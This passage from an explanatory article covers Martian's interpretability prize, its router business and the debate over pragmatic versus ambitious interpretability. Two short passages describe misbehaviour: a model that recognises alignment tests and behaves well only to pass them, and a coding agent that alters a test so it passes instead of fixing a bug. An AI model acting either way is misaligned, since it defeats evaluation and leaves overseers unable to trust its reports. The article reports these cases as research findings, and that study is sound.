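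The largest deal in the market supports the same conclusion. In August 2026 the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, which gives developers access to hundreds of models through one interface. Axios put the price at more than $8 billion. Fortune's *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (2026), published before the official announcement, put it at more than $7 billion and noted that investors had valued OpenRouter at a reported $1.3 billion only months before. OpenRouter's own statement (2026) gave no price but said the company had 90 employees and handled more than 10 trillion tokens a day.

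Little of that value seems to come from predicting which model will do best. OpenRouter has an automatic router, but The Pragmatic Engineer reports that it runs on Not Diamond's technology. Chris Clark, OpenRouter's co-founder, told Goldman that the hard parts of the business were working with model providers, monitoring thousands of connections and responding quickly to outages. In *Stripe reportedly acquires OpenRouter, the AI model router, for over $7bn*, Stanciuc (2026) interprets the purchase as a bet on metering and billing. Martian's founders were right that companies would want access to many models, but selling that access can be a very good business without any interpretability research.

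Better prediction could still be valuable at this scale. Suppose a routing company keeps a tenth of what it saves its customers. In the mixed pool that Varshney and colleagues tested, reading activations saved an extra 12.9% of the cost of always using the most expensive model. If customers would otherwise spend $100 million a year on that model, the improvement would earn the company about $1.3 million, enough for a few researchers. If they would otherwise spend $4 billion, roughly what OpenRouter's traffic would cost at an average price of $1 per million tokens, it would earn about $52 million, enough for a serious laboratory. This calculation is generous because it credits the whole improvement to interpretability, but it shows that the founders' argument depends on Martian becoming very large.

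That may be harder now than in 2023. Salesforce and Databricks are building routing into their own platforms, and Microsoft's *Model router in Foundry Models* (2026) describes another router. The Pragmatic Engineer expects almost every AI vendor to offer some form of routing. If so, profits from basic routing will probably shrink. A company that could predict performance much better than everyone else would still stand out, and interpretability would have the best chance of paying for itself there.

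Demand could also shift towards trust. Salesforce's chief architect, David Ward, told Goldman that cutting the bill was only the first phase and that compliance and governance would come next. That shift could help Martian, though customers can buy some kinds of trust without interpretability. TrustedRouter, a small competitor, sells privacy through confidential computing, which hides customers' prompts from the router.

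### Revenue and the products of 2026

Martian has said that its interpretability-based products have earned "substantial revenue". That claim depends heavily on which products count as interpretability-based. If the router is a commercial application of interpretability, as the company claimed at launch, then all of the router's revenue counts, including any from customers who only wanted a lower bill. Someone who thinks the router works mainly from past scores would count much less revenue.

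Revenue is also a poor guide to how much money is left for research. If a customer pays a routing company $100 for model use and the company passes $90 on to OpenAI or Anthropic, it might report revenue of $100 or $10, depending on its contracts and accounting. Salaries, servers and sales costs come out of the $10. Interpretability pays for itself only if it adds more profit than the research costs. Martian has not disclosed its revenue or profit, how many of its customers pay, or how much it spends on interpretability, so outsiders can't check whether the research pays for itself.

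Martian's work in 2026 is less closely connected to routing. The company removed routing from its home page in the same year that demand for routers rose sharply. It says there that it funds research through products, not consulting or one-off projects, because successful interpretability will need enormous computing power. This distinguishes it from Goodfire, which makes seven-figure deals, but the page doesn't identify the products.

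Martian released ARES, the Agentic Research and Evaluation Suite, on 30 January 2026, according to Plushcap. It is free, open-source software for training coding agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and a reward signal strengthens whatever worked. A coding agent is a language model plus ordinary software that runs commands and sends it the results. According to Martian's *ARES* documentation, the suite treats each request to the model as an observation and each reply as an action, so developers can train the model itself instead of treating the whole agent as a black box. The suite comes with tens of thousands of coding tasks whose results a computer can check, according to Plushcap's summary of Martian's launch post.

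The documentation describes ARES as useful for mechanistic interpretability because it gives researchers raw access to the model's requests and responses. But black-box methods also use these inputs and outputs. Researchers who run an open model inside ARES could also record its activations, and they might learn things from long tasks that they wouldn't from single questions. However, the suite's most direct use is to make coding agents more capable, which is the kind of work the founders said other companies' incentives would favour.

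Code Review Bench, released the following month, is also free and open source. Zverianskii and colleagues say the makers of code review tools need it because without a shared test "every company grades its own homework". Fixed tests tend to become less useful once companies optimise for them, so the benchmark combines controlled tests with continuing data on how developers respond to the tools in real projects. When the two disagree, the benchmark's maintainers can correct it. The benchmark fits the first part of Martian's research programme, careful measurement of what models do, but it measures behaviour without examining the models' internals. Martian called it a step "towards billion dollar benchmarks" in its launch post, although neither the benchmark nor ARES has a published price or a disclosed source of income.

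## The $1 million interpretability prize

In December 2025 Martian offered $1 million for interpretability research by people outside the company. This is its most visible spending on the field, equal to a ninth of its seed round. It isn't clear whether the money came from investors or from Martian's products, which the company says have earned substantial revenue. The company and Upadhyay, not Ginsberg, made the statements about the prize in the call for entries and in the press.

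### Terms

Applicants could come from any background, and the listed deadline was 1 February 2026. The prize offered grants for promising proposals and awards for finished work. Unlike awards, grants can help people who couldn't otherwise afford to do the research, because they can pay for salaries and computing before there are any results.

Martian described what it wanted in *Martian Interpretability Challenge, Part 2*, which it also posted on the forum LessWrong. The company would judge each paper by how much progress it could make on four problems. The post doesn't give the size or number of awards, the split between grants and awards, the judges' names or the date the results would be announced. It also has no terms on who would own the research, which could matter to applicants because Martian might use it in its products.

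### Four weaknesses

Martian is optimistic about interpretability, but it built the call around criticisms a sceptic could reasonably make. These are that the field's findings don't generalise, aren't useful, are incomplete and don't scale.

Martian gives saliency maps as one example of findings that don't generalise. A saliency map highlights the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a model, such as the ears in a photograph of a cat. Martian cites research showing that such maps can be independent of the model's parameters, the numerical settings it learned in training. A map that looks much the same after those settings are scrambled doesn't explain the model.

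Martian treats false explanations and narrow ones as a single problem, but an explanation can be narrow and still true. For example, a correct explanation of how a model adds two-digit numbers could be no help in understanding how it adds three-digit numbers. Martian groups the two because it thinks "the advantage of explanation over prediction is generalization". The argument for using mechanisms in a router depends on the same idea.

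Martian cites Google DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders as evidence that interpretability isn't useful. These networks, which rewrite activations as combinations of features, did worse on a safety-related classification task than a linear probe, a much simpler tool. The DeepMind team's own account in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* supports this criticism, but not the word "useless", which Martian's call attributes to a sceptic. The team had expected classifiers built on readable features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. It cut back this research because the results didn't justify the field's level of investment. It still considers sparse autoencoders powerful for finding things nobody thought to look for, such as a goal hidden inside a model.

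Martian's example of incompleteness is a circuit (a group of components that together carry out one task) in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. GPT-2 tends to continue "When Ann and Bob went to the shop, Bob gave a drink to" with "Ann", and researchers traced the components that produce the name. The circuit explains how GPT-2 completes sentences built on this template, but not how it works out whom a pronoun refers to in ordinary text.

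Reasoning models show the problem of scale. Most mechanistic methods examine a single forward pass, one run through the network that produces one token. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and each becomes part of the input for the next, so the process that leads to the answer is spread over the whole sequence. A complete explanation of one pass would cover only one step of that process. A form of this problem may explain why the linear probes that Lugoloobi and colleagues used for routing became less accurate as the model reasoned for longer.

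Other researchers share much of this diagnosis. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* also concludes that the methods need conceptual and practical improvements before they can deliver many of the benefits. In the conference talk *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, Belinkov argues that current methods still focus on simple tasks and small models. But this support isn't fully independent, because Belinkov and three co-authors of *Open Problems* gave Martian feedback on its call.

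### The work Martian wants

Martian's most demanding request is for better benchmarks. It says researchers often compare a new interpretability method only with other interpretability methods, so the method can look impressive just because the alternatives are weak. Martian wants comparisons with anything else that might do the job, including clever prompts, linear probes and further training. In its view, interpretability succeeds "only if it provides the tools that work the best". Martian also wants regression tests, which check that a change to one behaviour hasn't damaged others that already worked.

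One way to run such a comparison is to train a secret into a model and see which methods recover it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a study in which one group gave a model a hidden goal and other researchers, who didn't know the goal, tried to extract it.

The same essay has a good example of a simple method working best. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations that corresponded to recognising a test and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. The best version of that direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it, despite the effort the field had put into them.

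Martian's own performance figures for its router would fall short of this standard, because they don't include a comparison with a simpler router.

The call's second area is mathematics. Martian wants formal answers to basic questions, such as what makes an explanation correct and when two explanations are the same. Its researchers are exploring several foundations, including category theory, which the company had earlier used to explain model mapping. Martian doubts that the core difficulty is undoing superposition, which researchers assume is the main obstacle in much recent work, and suggests that the geometry of a model's representations may matter more. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons. A layer of 1,000 neurons has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. It can therefore store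 many extra features with slight interference between them, and a single neuron takes part in many unrelated features.

Martian also wants results that carry over from one model to another. A program might take the name-picking circuit from GPT-2 and look for its counterpart in a much larger model, though researchers would first have to define what counts as a counterpart. This work would probably help a router most, because a newly released model has no record of past scores. A quick way to find known strengths and faults inside the model could replace some of the testing, at least for open models.

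Finally, Martian seeks tools for regulators, company boards and auditors. Its boldest proposal, borrowed from arms control, is for developers to show that their models lack certain dangerous mechanisms without revealing trade secrets. Showing that a mechanism is absent is harder than finding one, because you have to account for everything in the model. Martian accepts that such checks would be limited but thinks they could be enough to support cooperation. Risk audits are a more modest use, where even partial findings could help.

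### Why the prize focuses on code

Martian chose code mainly because people can check it. Unlike an essay, a program has an exact meaning, and anyone can run it, inspect the values it holds at each step, and often use tests to determine whether it works. Martian also describes code generation as the largest industrial use of language models, so improvements would reach many users.

Exact meaning could help researchers check which values a model uses. Suppose a program sets *x* to 3, doubles it and prints the result. A researcher could look for the value 6 in the activations of a model reading the program, change it to 8, and see whether the model predicts that the program will print 8. If so, the researcher has causal evidence that the model uses that value, which is stronger than a correlation.

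But only the program is exact, not the network that wrote it. Two models could produce the same sorting function, one by recalling it from training and the other by working it out, and both would pass every test. Martian describes writing programs and interpreting models as inverse problems "in a sense", since one goes from a desired behaviour to a program and the other from a working system back to the program inside it. However, a network may not contain anything as tidy as a program.

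Some results on code would probably carry over to other behaviour. The same network often writes both code and prose, and coding agents plan, use tools and work through many steps, as other agents do. They can also misbehave in ways that are easy to check. An agent asked to fix a bug might instead change the test so it passes, and a researcher could compare the model's activations in honest and dishonest runs.

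It is much less certain that a signal found this way would also appear when a model flatters a user or conceals a plan. Those behaviours have no test suite. Martian warns that most mechanistic findings haven't been shown to hold beyond the narrow conditions in which researchers tested them, and a prize for work on code could produce more findings of that kind. But the call also asks for benchmarks that cover several domains, programming languages and human languages, which would be the right way to test whether a signal carries over.

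Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, addressed safety more directly in its own call for proposals. It wants methods that detect deceptive behaviour in language models and steer the models away from it, and it also requires tools to beat simpler baselines. But applicants would not have the clear right answers that code provides.

Martian has since connected the prize with longer tasks. According to Plushcap's summary, Martian's *Beyond Static Mechanistic Interpretability* (January 2026) uses the example of a coding agent to argue that researchers should track how an agent's internal state changes over a long task and find the decisions that matter most. One aim is to predict failure early enough to intervene. A router could also use such predictions to hand a failing task to a stronger model.

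### Reception and the split at NeurIPS

Martian launched the prize at NeurIPS, a major AI research conference that drew a record 26,000 people to San Diego. Perlo's NBC News article on the conference, *At AI’s biggest gathering, its inner workings remain a mystery*, gave the prize one sentence. Upadhyay told NBC News that interpretability was still at the stage of asking "What are electrons? Do electrons exist?", while a settled science could work on measuring electrons more precisely.

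Nine researchers gave Martian feedback on the call: Yonatan Belinkov, Stephen Casper, Leo Gao, Mor Geva, John Hewitt, Ana Marasović, Neel Nanda, Hadas Orgad and Jeff Phillips. Their feedback is not an endorsement of the prize or the company. Nanda, of Google DeepMind, and Gao, of OpenAI, were arguing that month for opposite approaches to interpretability.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained why the DeepMind team had given up on reverse-engineering whole models. They were disappointed by the progress of that work, including their own, and wanted research that would produce useful results within about ten years. They now choose a task with a measurable result and try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading a model's written reasoning. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, they still call full reverse-engineering "one bet among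 several".

Gao wants to understand neural networks fully. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he compares testing a model from the outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment reveals little, and the overall picture can mislead, whereas a proper debugger exposes wrong assumptions all at once. Gao also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones, so a safety method that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning.

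Gao's main evidence of progress is a comparison with the name-picking circuit in GPT-2, which has over two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words) with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in all. OpenAI's newer circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because his team trained new models to be easier to interpret rather than taking apart existing ones.

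OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes those models as working in simpler, more traceable steps. This is close to Ginsberg's original ambition to build a safer alternative to the transformer, with workings people could follow, although OpenAI's models are still transformers. So a large laboratory was funding such work, which its researchers call "a very ambitious bet" in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. The DeepMind team sees no sign that inherently interpretable models will become cheap enough to use at the frontier.

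One commenter on Gao's post doubted that full understanding was possible, arguing that no person could hold all the detail in a large model and that answering even one question with certainty would mean ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. If a good but uncertain argument is enough, it is unclear why the work should count as ambitious instead of pragmatic. Adam Gleave, co-founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, expressed a similar doubt to NBC News. He suspects that large networks have no simple explanation, though he still expects useful progress.

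NBC presented the disagreement as one between companies' interpretability teams. This slightly oversimplifies it, since Gao wrote under his post that it was his personal opinion and not necessarily his team's. Others have looked for a middle position. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a later reply to both Nanda and Gao, argues that each side makes an important point but misses something.

Martian's call asks for benchmarks, which would suit Nanda, and mathematical foundations, which would suit Gao, but the two are hard to judge by one standard. A new definition of a correct explanation might be valuable for decades without being a tool that outperforms a linear probe at anything, and a judge who took Martian's rule about the best tools literally would have to reject it.

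### Results so far

Martian was still inviting applications for the prize on its home page in January 2026, but by May the page no longer mentioned it. Plushcap's list of the company's blog posts runs to June 2026, and none of the titles announces a winner. One post is titled "AI Safety Grant Update", but nothing in the list connects it to the prize.

No grant, winner or resulting paper has come to light. Martian may have made awards privately, and any researchers who received grants in the spring could still be working on their papers.
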